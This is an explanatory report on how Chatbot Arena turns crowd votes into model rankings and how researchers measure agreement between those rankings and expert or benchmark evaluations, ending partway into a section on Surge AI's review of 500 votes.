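# Agreement between Chatbot Arena rankings and expert or task-based evaluations

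## How Arena turns votes into a ranking

Arena is a public website where anyone can ask two unnamed AI models a question, read the answers side by side and vote for the better one. The company that runs the site uses millions of these votes to compute a score for each model, and ranks the models by score on a public leaderboard. The best-known leaderboard covers language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and the firms that build them cite it widely.

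Researchers also ask experts to grade these models' answers, test the models on exam questions with known answers, and run the code the models write to see whether it works. The resulting rankings do not always match the one produced by Arena's voters. To judge how much a match or mismatch matters, readers need to know what an Arena vote records and how votes become a score.

### From prompt to vote

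A visitor types a prompt, such as "Can I take ibuprofen with my blood-pressure tablets?" The platform draws two models, sends the prompt to both and displays their answers anonymously, as A and B. Arena calls this a battle. Visitors can write any prompt they like, which the project's founding paper, *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), defends as a way to collect a wide range of real uses. The paper also explains that the site asks visitors to compare answers rather than score them because a large crowd would be unlikely to apply one scoring scheme consistently, but each person can say which of two answers they prefer.

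The visitor can vote that A is better, that B is better, that the two are tied, or that both are bad. Anyone who cannot decide can keep chatting with both models before voting. In the data up to January 2024, the average battle had 1.3 turns and the average answer was 269 tokens, or roughly 200 English words, so a typical vote rested on one fairly short answer from each model. The models' names appear only after the vote, and according to Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast after the names are revealed do not count. The platform then draws new models for the next prompt.

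Arena excludes some votes from the ranking, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). It discards battles in which the visitor tried to make a model reveal its identity (under 4% of votes in July 2025) and thins out prompts that recur very often (about 10% of votes). Since September 2025, it has also dropped votes from people whose voting pattern looks arbitrary.

In May 2026 Arena began to count votes from a second source. It turns one in ten of its ordinary chats with a single model into a battle, and counts only votes for A or B from these battles. Arena found two biases in the new votes. Visitors tended to favour the answer on the left, a small but clear case of something other than the answer affecting votes. A model also had an advantage if it came from the same company as the model used earlier in the conversation. Arena now estimates both effects and removes them from the scores.

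### From votes to scores

A simple count of wins would not give a fair ranking. A win over a strong model should weigh more than a win over a weak one, and many pairs of models have never met, because the platform retired the older model before the newer one existed. Arena handles both difficulties with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 in which the chance that one competitor beats another depends only on the difference between their ratings. On Arena's scale the formula is

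P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400))

where R_A and R_B are the Arena scores of the two models. With equal scores the chance is one half. If A leads by 10 points, the power of ten is 10^(−0.025), or 0.944, and the chance is 1/1.944, or 51.4%: of 1,000 decisive votes A should win about 514 and B about 486. A lead of 100 points gives 64%, and a lead of 400 points 91%. Chiang and colleagues write the formula with the number e in place of 10 and without the 400. The two versions differ only in their units, and Arena's units are those of Elo, the rating system of chess, which the site used before it changed to Bradley-Terry in December 2023.

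A program finds the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. Suppose that A beats B in 64% of their battles and B beats C in 64% of theirs. A then scores 100 points above B, and B 100 points above C. The formula implies that A would beat C 76% of the time, even if those two have never met. If they have met and A won only 70% of their battles, no three scores fit all the results exactly, so the program picks the scores that fit best overall. Such mismatches are to be expected with language models, since one may be better at verse and another at code, and a single score can't show that difference. Chiang and colleagues do not claim that the formula is strictly true, but they point out that statisticians can still compute valid margins of error for the scores when it is not.

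A score of 1,500 has meaning only in relation to the other scores on the list, because adding 50 points to every model's score would not change any prediction. If all the models gave worse medical advice next year but visitors' preferences between them stayed the same, the ranking would not change.

The formula has no term for draws. Chiang and colleagues allow a vote to take any value between 0 and 1, so a draw can count as half a win for each model and pull their scores closer together. Draws are common, making up over a third of the votes in one set of Chatbot Arena data. A visitor may choose a draw because both answers were right or because the difference was too hard to make out, and half a win each represents neither reason well. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) question the usual practice of adjusting both models' ratings after a draw in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*.

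Uneven numbers of battles cause a different problem. University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) reports on a comparison of rating systems, which found that Bradley-Terry could be accurate, but only when models had similar numbers of comparisons. Otherwise, a newer model might look stronger than it was. In April 2025 LMArena, as the platform was then called, said that it showed the best and newest models more often, both to please visitors and to settle new scores quickly. Under the current policy, described in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, each public model typically has the same chance of being chosen for a battle, with adjustments.

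The remedy is to give more weight to battles between models that are rarely paired. Chiang and colleagues already included such weights in their method, and the platform introduced an improved version in July 2025. These weights correct for the platform's choice of pairs, but they cannot replace missing votes, and the company acknowledges that they widen the margins of error.

### Margins of error and shared ranks

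On 22 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led Arena's text leaderboard with 1,527 points (Arena, 2026). Gemini 4 Argon was second with 1,520, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 was fifteenth with 1,493. By the formula, the leader should win 51.0% of decisive votes against the runner-up and 54.9% against the fifteenth-place model. Even Granite 4.1 8B, a small model with 1,305 points, should win about 22% of decisive votes against the leader. The order near the top therefore reflects slight majorities, and many voters would choose the lower-ranked model's answer.

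Differences this small are hard to separate from chance. Arena publishes a 95% confidence interval with each score, a range calculated by a method that would capture the true score in 95 of 100 repetitions. By a rough calculation, two models that met only each other would need about 9,500 decisive votes to distinguish a 7-point lead from chance. Arena lists a model only after it has at least 1,000 votes, and typically more. With only 1,000 votes against opponents of similar strength, the margin is about 20 points in each direction, which makes the whole interval wider than the gap between first and fifteenth place.

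For this reason, Arena long let models with close scores share a rank. A model's rank was one plus the number of models whose intervals lay entirely above its own, so several could tie for first. Since November 2025, the leaderboard has ranked each model separately by score and shown a rank spread beside it, which runs from the best to the worst rank that the intervals allow.

Suppose every score in November 2026 had a margin of 5 points. Gemini 4 Carbon would then lie between 1,522 and 1,532 and Gemini 4 Argon between 1,515 and 1,525. These ranges overlap, so Argon could be first. It could also be fourth, since the next two models, both with 1,512 points, could be as high as 1,517. The list would show Argon in second place with a spread of 1 to 4. The spread is better than the single rank for comparing Arena with another test, because two lists may disagree about second and fourth place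 without any real conflict.

A confidence interval accounts only for random sampling error in the votes. If visitors regularly prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, collecting ten times as many votes will narrow the interval but will not change that preference.

### The platform in 2026

Chatbot Arena started in April 2023 within LMSYS, a research collective with roots at Berkeley. It moved to its own website in September 2024, and LMSYS's *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena* (2024) described the move as a way to give the platform more independence. In April 2025 the team turned the project into a company called LMArena (Maginative, *Chatbot Arena Rebrands as LMArena, Becomes a Company*). The company shortened its name to Arena on 28 January 2026, explaining that it had "outgrown the 'LM'", short for "language model". Since September 2025 it has also sold evaluations,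 and its customers include the laboratories whose models it ranks.

The company publishes several vote counts, so it matters which one is used. The founding paper reported about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 people by January 2024, fewer than three per person. On 29 June 2026, chief executive Angelopoulos gave a total of more than 82 million in *$100M in eight months*, but that covers the whole platform, including votes on pictures, videos and code. The count for the text leaderboard is more relevant for comparing language models, and it stood at 9,241,799 votes and 427 models on 22 November 2026.

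"The Arena ranking" can now refer to any of several rankings. In November 2026, Arena (2026) listed separate leaderboards for text, web search, reading images and documents, web development, and generating images and videos. It also had a group for agents, systems that carry out work in many steps, which it ranked using users' behaviour as well as their votes. Readers can filter the text leaderboard by the occupation that prompts relate to. Software and information technology accounts for 3,086,586 votes, a third of the total, and Gemini 4 Carbon leads that category by 1 point, compared with 7 points on the text leaderboard overall. For text and three other leaderboards, Arena also publishes scores with and without style control, a correction for the effect of length and formatting on votes. A claim that Arena agrees or disagrees with another test is therefore incomplete unless it specifies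 the leaderboard, the category, the date and whether style control was applied.

### Other yardsticks

Chiang and colleagues classify tests of language models by whether the questions are fixed or continually new, and whether responses are judged against a known answer or by somebody's preference. Arena uses new questions and judges by preference. The case they make for both choices is reasonable. Fixed questions can leak into training data, and many requests to a chatbot have no single right answer. But voters have limited knowledge and time, and other evaluations can catch what they miss.

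In the ibuprofen example, answer A is two plain lines, with a warning that the drug can raise blood pressure and, together with some tablets, harm the kidneys. Answer B is warm, long and neatly arranged, but says the combination is safe. The visitor votes for B. A pharmacist would have noticed the missing warning, because experts can recognise errors and omissions in a subject that the voter came to ask about. However, experts are expensive, so studies with them tend to be small, and they do not always agree.

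An automatic judge, a language model prompted to compare or grade answers, costs far less. A researcher can have it judge every model on the same questions and give it a correct answer or a list of points to check, whereas an Arena visitor has one prompt and two answers. However, its judgments may not be independent of human votes, because its developers may have tuned it to reproduce them.

Scores on tests with known answers don't depend on a judge's taste. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, gives no credit for a wrong answer, however appealing it is. Measures of task success go further by checking whether the model completed the work, such as whether a program passes its tests, which a reader who only skims the code may not be able to tell. Both kinds of measure favour problems with a checkable result, so they exclude much of what people bring to a chatbot, such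 as a letter of condolence or a decision about a job.

Finally, votes don't measure the consequences for people who act on an answer. The visitor with the blood-pressure tablets may take the ibuprofen or call the pharmacist, and may be well or ill a week later, but Arena has already recorded the vote by then. Only a study that follows people after the conversation can find out what the advice did, and such studies are slow and difficult to run.

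None of these measures is always the right standard for judging votes. The quality of a birthday poem depends mostly on whether the reader likes it, so an expert's objection would be irrelevant. A programmer who runs both pieces of code before voting has checked whether they work. But the visitor who asked about ibuprofen did so because they didn't know the answer. A vote records which answer looked better when the voter read it, so the question is when that answer was also the better one.

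## How agreement between two rankings is measured

Researchers can compare individual Arena votes with an expert's judgement of the same battles, or they can check whether the same models rank highest in Arena and in another evaluation. The two comparisons can give very different results. Errors in single votes may cancel out over thousands of battles, or they may all favour the same model.

### Agreement on single comparisons

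The usual measure for single comparisons is the agreement rate. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) gives the formula for an automatic judge and a person, and it works for any two judges:

agreement rate = comparisons on which both judges give the same verdict / all comparisons

The agreement rate depends on how ties are counted. Suppose a visitor and an expert judge the same 100 pairs of answers. They pick the same winner on 56 pairs and opposite winners on 14. Both call a tie on 10 pairs, and only one of them does on the remaining 20. If a tie counts as a verdict, they agree on 66 of 100 pairs, or 66%. If the researcher drops every pair that either judge called a tie, they agree on 56 of 70, or 80%. Both figures are correct, so two studies' agreement rates may differ only because they treat ties differently.

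Some agreement also arises by chance. If two judges each pick A on 40 of 100 pairs, B on 40 and a tie on 20, they would be expected to agree on 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 36% of pairs, even if neither read the answers. Without ties, chance agreement is 50%. Cohen's kappa, a common correction, is (observed − chance) / (1 − chance), which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. In the example, kappa is 0.47 with ties and 0.60 without them.

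The agreement rate also depends on which pairs are compared. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, reports that the agreement of automatic judges fell toward 70% for models close in quality. A low rate may mean that the judges use different criteria, or only that the answers were hard to tell apart. Knowing how often two experts agree on the same pairs helps in interpreting the rate.

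A high agreement rate does not guarantee similar rankings. Suppose ten models meet equally often, so that each takes part in a fifth of all battles. Visitors and experts agree on 90% of battles, but every disagreement involves the same model, with visitors voting for it and experts voting for its opponent. The two groups then disagree on half of that model's battles, and it could win 75% of its battles with visitors but only 25% with experts. If the disagreements were spread randomly across all the models, the two groups could agree far less often and still produce almost the same ranking.

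### Correlation between two lists

For whole rankings, researchers mostly use one of three correlation coefficients, all of which run from −1 to 1. Pearson's coefficient uses the scores themselves:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²]

Here x is a model's Arena score, y is its score on the other evaluation, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages. The coefficient is 1 if the points lie on a rising straight line. One very weak model at the bottom of both lists can raise it considerably. A curved relationship lowers it, even when both lists rank the models in the same order.

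Spearman's rho applies Pearson's formula to ranks instead of scores. If no models share a rank, it simplifies to

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Kendall's tau looks at every possible pair of models and counts the pairs that both lists put in the same order (C) and in opposite orders (D):

τ = (C − D) / [n(n − 1)/2]

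Kendall's coefficient is the easiest to explain: a value of 0.8 means that the two rankings put 90% of pairs in the same order. But both rank coefficients count a swap between two models the same whether 1 point or 100 points separate them, and whether they are at the top or the bottom of the list.

For example, two lists might rank ten models, A to J, identically except that one begins A, B, C and the other begins C, B, A. Models A and C each differ by two places, so the sum of squared rank differences is 8 and Spearman's rho is 1 − 48/990, or 0.95. Three of the 45 pairs are in a different order, so Kendall's tau is (42 − 3)/45, or 0.87. Many papers would report either figure as strong agreement, even though a buyer choosing among the top three models would find them in opposite orders on the two lists.

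The coefficients are high because the other seven models agree, and adding or removing such models changes the result:

| Models included | Spearman | Kendall |
|---|---|---|
| Top 3 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Top 5 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| All 10 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| All 10, plus 10 weaker models in the same order | 0.99 | 0.97 |

Pearson's coefficient can be higher still. It is 0.998 if the top three score 1,500, 1,495 and 1,490, the others run from 1,460 down to 1,280 in steps of 30, and the second list swaps only the scores of A and C. How much the reversal should worry the buyer depends on the size of the gap between A and C. A 10-point lead on Arena means only a slight majority of votes, so by Arena's measure the choice hardly matters. It matters a great deal if the second ranking comes from a coding test on which C solves 80% of the tasks and A solves 60%. Spearman's and Kendall's coefficients are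 the same in both cases.

### The choice of models

A correlation tends to shrink when the sample covers only a narrow part of the range, an effect statisticians call range restriction. Perlitz, Gera and colleagues (2024) studied it in real rankings in *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?*, using results up to January 2024 for more than 200 models. They compared Chatbot Arena with MMLU, with BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of difficult reasoning tasks) and with AlpacaEval, which uses an automatic judge. The Kendall correlation depended on whether they included Arena's top 5, 10 or 15 models. Two tests often agreed well over a wide range of models but poorly over the few best.

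To check whether this pattern was general, Perlitz and colleagues compared randomly drawn sets of models with equally large sets of models adjacent in the ranking, such as those ranked third to seventh. The adjacent models gave lower correlations, and the difference grew as the sets became smaller. Correlations for small sets also varied widely between draws, with a standard deviation of nearly 0.25. The correlation between Chatbot Arena and MT-bench, a set of 80 questions with follow-ups, ranged from about 0.65 to 0.99 depending on how many models they used.

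Measured agreement also depends on which ranking Arena is compared with. With 20 models drawn at random, Chatbot Arena's Kendall correlation was 0.87 with MT-bench, 0.82 with AlpacaEval and 0.76 with MMLU, but only 0.36 with Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which combined MMLU with other tests that have known answers. The same data could therefore be used to argue that Arena agrees with other tests or that it doesn't. The choice of coefficient matters too, since Pearson correlations were about 0.2 higher than Kendall correlations. On the study's fitted line, a Kendall correlation of 0.7 corresponds to a Pearson correlation of 0.81, so if "high" agreement means anything above 0.8, the same result can qualify under one coefficient and not the other.

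The study makes four recommendations, which its software package, BenchBench, puts into practice:

- compare a new test with the combined result of several established tests, and not with a single one;
- use at least ten models, drawn at random from the whole range;
- report the correlation for close neighbours as well, in groups of 5, 10 and 20;
- judge a correlation against those that other tests achieve with the same reference, and not against a fixed threshold.

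When the team applied its advice on reference tests, models and thresholds together, the standard deviation of the results fell from 0.31 to 0.10. (The NeurIPS version, *Benchmark Agreement Testing Done Right*, gives the number of tests as over 40, while the 2024 abstract gives it as over 50.) For someone choosing between leading models, the advice about neighbours is probably the most useful. A random sample from the whole range gives a steadier number, but it measures agreement across that range, which is not what this reader needs to know. A weakness of the relative threshold is that a test can pass despite agreeing poorly with the reference if the other tests also agree poorly, because its correlation only has to be no more than one standard deviation below their average.

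A high correlation between two tests, even among closely ranked models, would not show that they measure the same ability. Perlitz and colleagues point out that strong models tend to be strong at many tasks, so tests of quite different abilities may still rank models alike.

### The ceiling set by noise

Two tests of exactly the same quality would not correlate perfectly, because every score contains some luck. Statisticians describe the amount of luck by a test's reliability, the share of the variation between scores that comes from real differences between the models. If a test has a reliability of 0.9 and somebody runs it again with new questions or new voters, the old and new scores should correlate at about 0.9. The psychologist Charles Spearman worked out in 1904 how this limits a correlation between two tests:

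observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

The true correlation cannot exceed 1, so the observed correlation can be at most the square root of the product of the two rankings' reliabilities. With reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, this ceiling is √0.72, or 0.85. An observed correlation of 0.80 is therefore close to the maximum, and the estimate of the true correlation is 0.80/0.85, or 0.94.

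The formula applies to Pearson's coefficient, but noise lowers rank correlations in much the same way. With a small set of models, the observed correlation can exceed the ceiling by chance. The formula also assumes that the errors in the two tests are independent. If both rankings used some of the same votes, they would share those votes' errors, and the correlation could be too high.

Noise also explains much of the effect of range restriction. Suppose real quality varies across a list with a standard deviation of 30 Arena points and the error in each score has a standard deviation of 10. Reliability is the real variance divided by the total, 900/(900 + 100), or 0.9. Among the top models, the standard deviation of real quality may be only 10 points while the error stays the same, so reliability drops to 100/200, or 0.5. If a second test starts with a reliability of 0.8 and its range narrows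 in the same proportion, its reliability drops to 0.31. The ceiling on the correlation between the two sets of scores then falls from 0.85 to 0.39.

So an expert panel could reward exactly the same quality as Arena's voters and still show a correlation of only 0.39 among the top models. Perlitz and colleagues similarly argue that we should not expect a test to match another test's top three models if it cannot reliably separate its own. Their analysis does not correct the published scores for this unreliability, so it cannot show how much of the disagreement at the top is real. Researchers can estimate a test's reliability by splitting its votes or questions at random into halves, scoring the models on each half and correlating the results. This somewhat understates the reliability of the full test because each half contains less data.

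### Three measures that use margins of error

Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, object that Pearson's and Spearman's coefficients do not account for how unstable a ranking is. They propose three other measures for evaluating their own test, Arena-Hard, in which an automatic judge grades answers to 500 difficult prompts from Chatbot Arena. All three measures rely on bootstrapping, in which a program draws a new sample from the test's results, with repeats allowed, and recalculates every score. The researchers did this 100 times and used the spread of the recalculated scores to calculate a confidence interval for each model.

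Separability is the share of model pairs whose 95% confidence intervals do not overlap. Among the 190 pairs formed by 20 leading models of April 2024, Chatbot Arena separated 85.8% and MT-bench only 22.6%. The measure is conservative, since two intervals can overlap slightly even when the difference between the models is statistically significant. Separability is calculated from a single ranking and does not measure whether the order is right, so a test that gave the highest score to the longest answers might still separate models extremely well.

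Agreement with confidence intervals compares two rankings one pair of models at a time. A pair scores 1 if both rankings separate the two models in the same order, −1 if both separate them in opposite orders, and 0 if either ranking fails to separate them. The result is the average score over all pairs. MT-bench had a Spearman correlation of 89.9% with Chatbot Arena but a confidence agreement of 26.6%, because it could not separate most pairs.

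Under the definition, confidence agreement cannot exceed the separability of either list, yet the reported 26.6% is higher than MT-bench's separability of 22.6%. The calculation probably left some undecided pairs out of the average. Middling values are also ambiguous. A score of 0.3, for example, could mean that the lists agree on 30% of pairs and the rest are undecided, or that they agree on 65% and contradict each other on 35%. Researchers could resolve this ambiguity by publishing the numbers of agreeing, contradictory and undecided pairs.

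The Brier score, which meteorologists have long used to grade forecasts, treats a test as a forecaster of Arena's order:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ(P − O)²

N is the number of pairs, and P is the probability, according to the bootstrap, that one model scores below the other. O is 1 if that model ranks lower on Arena and 0 if it ranks higher. Lower scores are better. A test that assigns 90% probability to the correct order adds 0.01 for that pair, and one that assigns 60% adds 0.16. If the order is wrong, the same probabilities add 0.81 and 0.36, so being confident in a wrong order is penalized more than being unsure of a correct one. A test that assigned 50% to every pair would score 0.25.

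Spearman's coefficient misses the size of the difference between models. The Brier score, which Li and colleagues present as a way to capture it, does so only partly. With enough prompts, a bootstrap will give a nearly 100% probability that one model is better even when the difference is tiny, because P measures the certainty of the order rather than how much better the model is. The formula also treats Arena's order as certain, even for pairs of models that Arena's confidence intervals do not separate.

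### Two votes out of 57,477

Arena's confidence intervals cover only random variation in the votes. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tests how few votes someone would have to delete to change the ranking if they could choose which ones.

Trying every combination of votes would take far too long, so their program uses a shortcut. It fits the Bradley-Terry scores to all the votes and picks two models with similar scores, one inside the top group and one outside it. It then estimates how much each vote contributes to the gap between them and removes the votes that do most to keep the current order. Finally, it refits the scores without those votes to check whether the order has changed. This check rules out false alarms, but the program may overlook some fragile rankings because the estimate can miss votes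 that matter only in combination.

Deleting two votes from a published set of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes was enough to make two versions of GPT-4 swap first and second place. In both votes, a GPT-4 version had lost to a much weaker model, once on a question about packaging Python code and once on a student's request for C++ project ideas. GPT-5.1, a newer model, judged GPT-4's answer clearly better both times. Changing one member of the top three took 29 deletions, compared with three for the top five and one each for the top ten and top twenty.

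The human-judged version of MT-bench was far more stable, and replacing its leader took 92 deletions out of 3,355 votes (2.74%). Huang and colleagues suggest this may be because its judges were experts, mostly graduate students, and its questions were carefully written. But it ranked only six models, which leaves less room for the close rivals that make a leader easier to replace. When the team removed all battles involving the second-placed model from the Chatbot Arena data, replacing the leader took 38 deletions, and when they removed the second to fifth models, it took 63. A ranking can also be fragile without any voters, since deleting 17 of 109,892 NBA games changed the top team. The comparison with MT-bench is therefore weak evidence that experts give more stable rankings.

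Huang and colleagues first posted the paper in August 2025 and revised it in 2026. The current version includes a test that answers the objection that Arena already published confidence intervals and let close models share a rank. Under those rules, the group in first place still changed after 29 deletions. The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* quotes the senior author, Tamara Broderick of MIT, as saying of such voters that "maybe they mis-clicked or weren't paying attention". The article includes no reply from Arena to this study, but it mentions that the company rejected criticism in an earlier study about private testing.

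The result is a good reason not to rely on first place alone, but a much weaker reason to doubt the ranking as a whole. In a list of ten models, swapping first and second lowers Spearman's coefficient only from 1 to 0.99 and Kendall's from 1 to 0.96, and the study did not find that a few deletions could send a leading model to the bottom. Random losses are also unlikely to remove exactly the most damaging votes. When the team deleted 1% of the Chatbot Arena votes at random, or about 575, the same model stayed first in 77 of 100 trials. The dataset is also old and much smaller than the one behind the current text leaderboard. With more votes, each one counts for less, but a narrower gap between the leaders makes first place easier to change, so the figure of two votes may not hold today.

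### Questions to ask of a reported correlation

Interpreting a claim such as "0.9 correlation with Arena" requires knowing which models it covers. If they range from the best models to small, outdated ones, the figure is weak evidence of agreement about the best models, which need a separate figure. The date of the ranking also matters, because the models change over time. The comparison by Li and colleagues used Chatbot Arena's ranking of 13 April 2024, which included models such as GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2, and its result may not hold for the models of 2026.

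Measured agreement can also vary with the Arena category used for comparison. In the same study, Arena-Hard's Spearman correlation was 93.2% with the ranking for all English prompts and 96.7% with the ranking for hard English prompts.

The correlation should also be reported with a confidence interval. By a standard approximation, a Pearson correlation of 0.9 has a 95% interval from about 0.62 to 0.98 with ten models, and from about 0.76 to 0.96 with twenty. The approximation treats the models as independent, but versions from the same company usually have much in common, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

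## Whether individual votes match expert judgements

The most direct way to check an Arena vote is to show an expert the same two answers and see whether they pick the same winner. Researchers who built Chatbot Arena published two such comparisons in 2024. Experts agreed with voters on roughly three battles in four, and with each other slightly more often. An earlier paper from the same group reports how often experts agree with each other, but it did not have voters and experts judge the same answers.

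### Agreement in the developers' own studies

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, recruited 58 people whom they called expert-level labellers. Most were graduate students, drawn from more than ten universities, and the team considered them more skilled than ordinary crowd workers. The labellers compared six models' answers to the two-part questions of MT-bench. They were paid $20 for 20 questions, which the team estimated at about $35 an hour, so they averaged under two minutes per question, with two pairs of answers to read each time. The instructions listed criteria such as accuracy, depth and creativity, some mathematics and reasoning questions came with a reference solution, and labellers could skip up to five questions. When two labellers both picked a winner, they agreed 81% of the time on the first answers and 82% on the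 follow-ups. With ties included, the rates were 63% and 67%.

The paper also uses 3,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, but no expert judged those battles. Only automatic judges, chiefly GPT-4, assessed both the Arena battles and the MT-bench battles that experts judged. GPT-4 agreed with 85% of the experts' decisive judgements on MT-bench and 87% of the visitors' decisive votes on Chatbot Arena. Because the battles were different, these figures do not set even a minimum for agreement between voters and experts. The paper's headline result of over 80% agreement compares GPT-4 with people, so it does not measure agreement between voters and experts either.

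Chiang and colleagues made the direct comparison. They drew 160 battles at random in which GPT-4 Turbo had faced either Llama-2-13B or GPT-3.5 Turbo, and gave them to graduate students at Berkeley. The students did not know which model had written which answer. They checked the models' claims with a search engine and took three to five minutes per battle on average. (The wording leaves open whether 160 is the total or the number for each pair of models. One of the published rates, 83.1%, fits 133 battles out of 160 and no whole number out of 80, which suggests 160 per pair.)

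Chou, Dunlap and colleagues (2024), in *VisionArena*, did the same for battles about images. Four PhD students recorded which answer they preferred in English-language battles, five for each pair of models, giving 516 labels. For 100 of the battles, the team had labels from three experts and could compare the experts with one another.

| Battles | Voter and expert agree | Two experts agree |
|---|---|---|
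| GPT-4 Turbo against Llama-2-13B | 72.8% and 77.8% | 89.8% |
| GPT-4 Turbo against GPT-3.5 Turbo | 73.8% and 83.1% | 79.4% |
| Image battles, without ties | 72% | 77% |
| Image battles, with ties | 56% | 59% |

In the first two rows, each percentage in the middle column belongs to one of two experts. Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement between experts to prompts with no single right answer. They attribute most of the remaining gap, between 5 and 10 points, to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. That is plausible, because the experts checked facts and many voters presumably did not, but the agreement rates alone are not enough to confirm it. The gap is also inconsistent, since in the battles against GPT-3.5 Turbo the second expert agreed with the voters more often than with the first expert. The samples are small too. An agreement rate of 75% has a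 margin of error of about 7 points with 160 battles and 8 or 9 points with 100, so a 5-point gap may be partly or entirely due to chance.

These agreement rates imply rough error rates if one answer in every image battle really is better and voters and experts all make mistakes independently of each other. Two experts who agree 77% of the time would then each be wrong in about 13% of battles, and a voter who agrees with such an expert 72% of the time would be wrong in about 20%. On these assumptions, voters are less accurate than experts, but a single expert's verdict is still far from a perfect standard.

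The "experts" in all three papers were mostly graduate students, and in the 2024 comparison of text answers their main advantages over visitors were time and a search engine. Such a student would have a good chance of finding the missing warning in the ibuprofen answer, but is not a pharmacist. The voters may have been similar people, since Chiang and colleagues expected Chatbot Arena's users to be mainly hobbyists and researchers interested in language models. Agreement between two such similar groups is weak evidence of how professionals would judge answers in their own field. Leaderboards based on specialists' votes test this more directly.

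### What an uneven match can show

GPT-4 Turbo was much stronger than both its opponents, so the first two rows of the table are hard to interpret. The first expert preferred it in 89.4% of the battles against Llama-2-13B. Ignoring ties, someone who always chose GPT-4 Turbo without reading anything would have agreed with this expert about that often, while the actual voters agreed 72.8% of the time. Always choosing GPT-4 Turbo would also have produced higher agreement than the voters reached in the other three comparisons.

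Correcting for chance gives a similar result. Voters gave GPT-4 Turbo 81.2% of the wins against Llama-2-13B. If voters and the first expert had kept their respective win rates but reached their verdicts independently, they would have agreed on about 75% of battles, slightly more than they did. Ties would lower this figure, and the published table does not report them separately, so the comparison doesn't show that the votes contained no information. But 73% agreement is much less impressive than it sounds when most verdicts favor the same model.

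The win rates are more useful here than the agreement rates:

| Share of wins for GPT-4 Turbo | Voters | Expert 1 | Expert 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against Llama-2-13B | 81.2% | 89.4% | 86.9% |
| Against GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.3% | 82.5% | 89.4% |

Voters and both experts put GPT-4 Turbo clearly ahead, but the voters gave it a smaller lead. Its 81.2% win rate against Llama-2-13B among voters corresponds to a lead of about 250 points on Arena's scale, while the average of the two experts' win rates corresponds to about 350. The experts disagreed about the two weaker models. Against GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 Turbo did better than Llama-2-13B according to the voters and the first expert, but slightly worse according to the second.

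Shrinking a 250-point lead does not change the order of the models. Near the top of the current text leaderboard, only a few points separate neighbouring models, so their order depends heavily on what kind of mistake voters make.

### Equal agreement, opposite order

Suppose experts judge 2,000 battles between models A and B and prefer A in 1,100 of them, or 55%. Voters see the same battles and disagree with the experts on 420, or 21%. The agreement rate is therefore 79%, about the same as between two experts in one of the comparisons above. The table shows two ways the 420 disagreements could be distributed.

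| | Equal errors | One-sided errors |
|---|---|---|
| A's 1,100 wins that voters give to B | 231 (21%) | 330 (30%) |
| B's 900 wins that voters give to A | 189 (21%) | 90 (10%) |
| Agreement rate | 79% | 79% |
| Battles that A wins by vote | 1,058 (53%) | 860 (43%) |

In the first case, A's lead on Arena's scale falls from 35 points to 20. In the second case, A ends up 49 points behind. A study of agreement would find 79% agreement in both cases.

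The general formula is

A's share of the votes = w(1 − a) + (1 − w)b

where w is the share of battles that A wins according to experts, a is the share of those wins that voters overturn, and b is the share of B's wins that they overturn. If a and b have the same value e, A's lead over 50% shrinks by the factor 1 − 2e. Here that turns 5 points into 2.9. The order cannot change unless voters are wrong more than half the time. If the errors are one-sided, the order changes as soon as A loses more battles through them than its lead contains, which means a net loss of 5 in every 100 here. Voters could agree with experts on 94% of battles and still put B first, provided that all their mistakes went against A.

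Whether voters err in the same direction therefore matters more than how often they err. More votes can average out random carelessness, but not a shared preference for a feature more common in one model's answers, such as length or elaborate formatting.

The lower win rates that voters gave GPT-4 Turbo don't show whether voters' errors favoured one model, since equal errors would also have pulled the rates towards 50%. A study could test this by counting the wins that experts overturned for each model. If voters and experts disagree on 21% of battles, measuring one model's net gain or loss to within 5 percentage points takes about 320 battles. That is twice the sample that Chiang and colleagues describe, and about 21 hours of work at four minutes per battle. Separating the top two models on the present leaderboard would take many times more battles.

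Chou and colleagues come closer to testing whether voters' errors favour particular models, because they also fitted Bradley-Terry scores to their experts' labels and compared them with the scores from votes. The Pearson correlation was 0.88 and Spearman's was 0.87. Large one-sided errors in favour of several models would have lowered both. However, the models ranged from GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro to much weaker open models, and such a wide range tends to raise correlations. The battles in the dataset cover 17 models, so each expert score rests on only about 60 labels and has a margin of error of about 90 points. This noise probably lowered the correlations. It also means that the experts' scores can support the broad order of the ranking, but cannot show whether voters ranked two neighbouring models correctly.

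### Surge AI's reading of 500 votes

Surge AI, which sells expert labelling to AI developers, reported much lower agreement. Its staff analysed 500 votes from the leaderboard, then called LMArena, and disagreed with 52% of them. The company argues that voters skim for two seconds and choose the longer, more heavily formatted or more confident answer.

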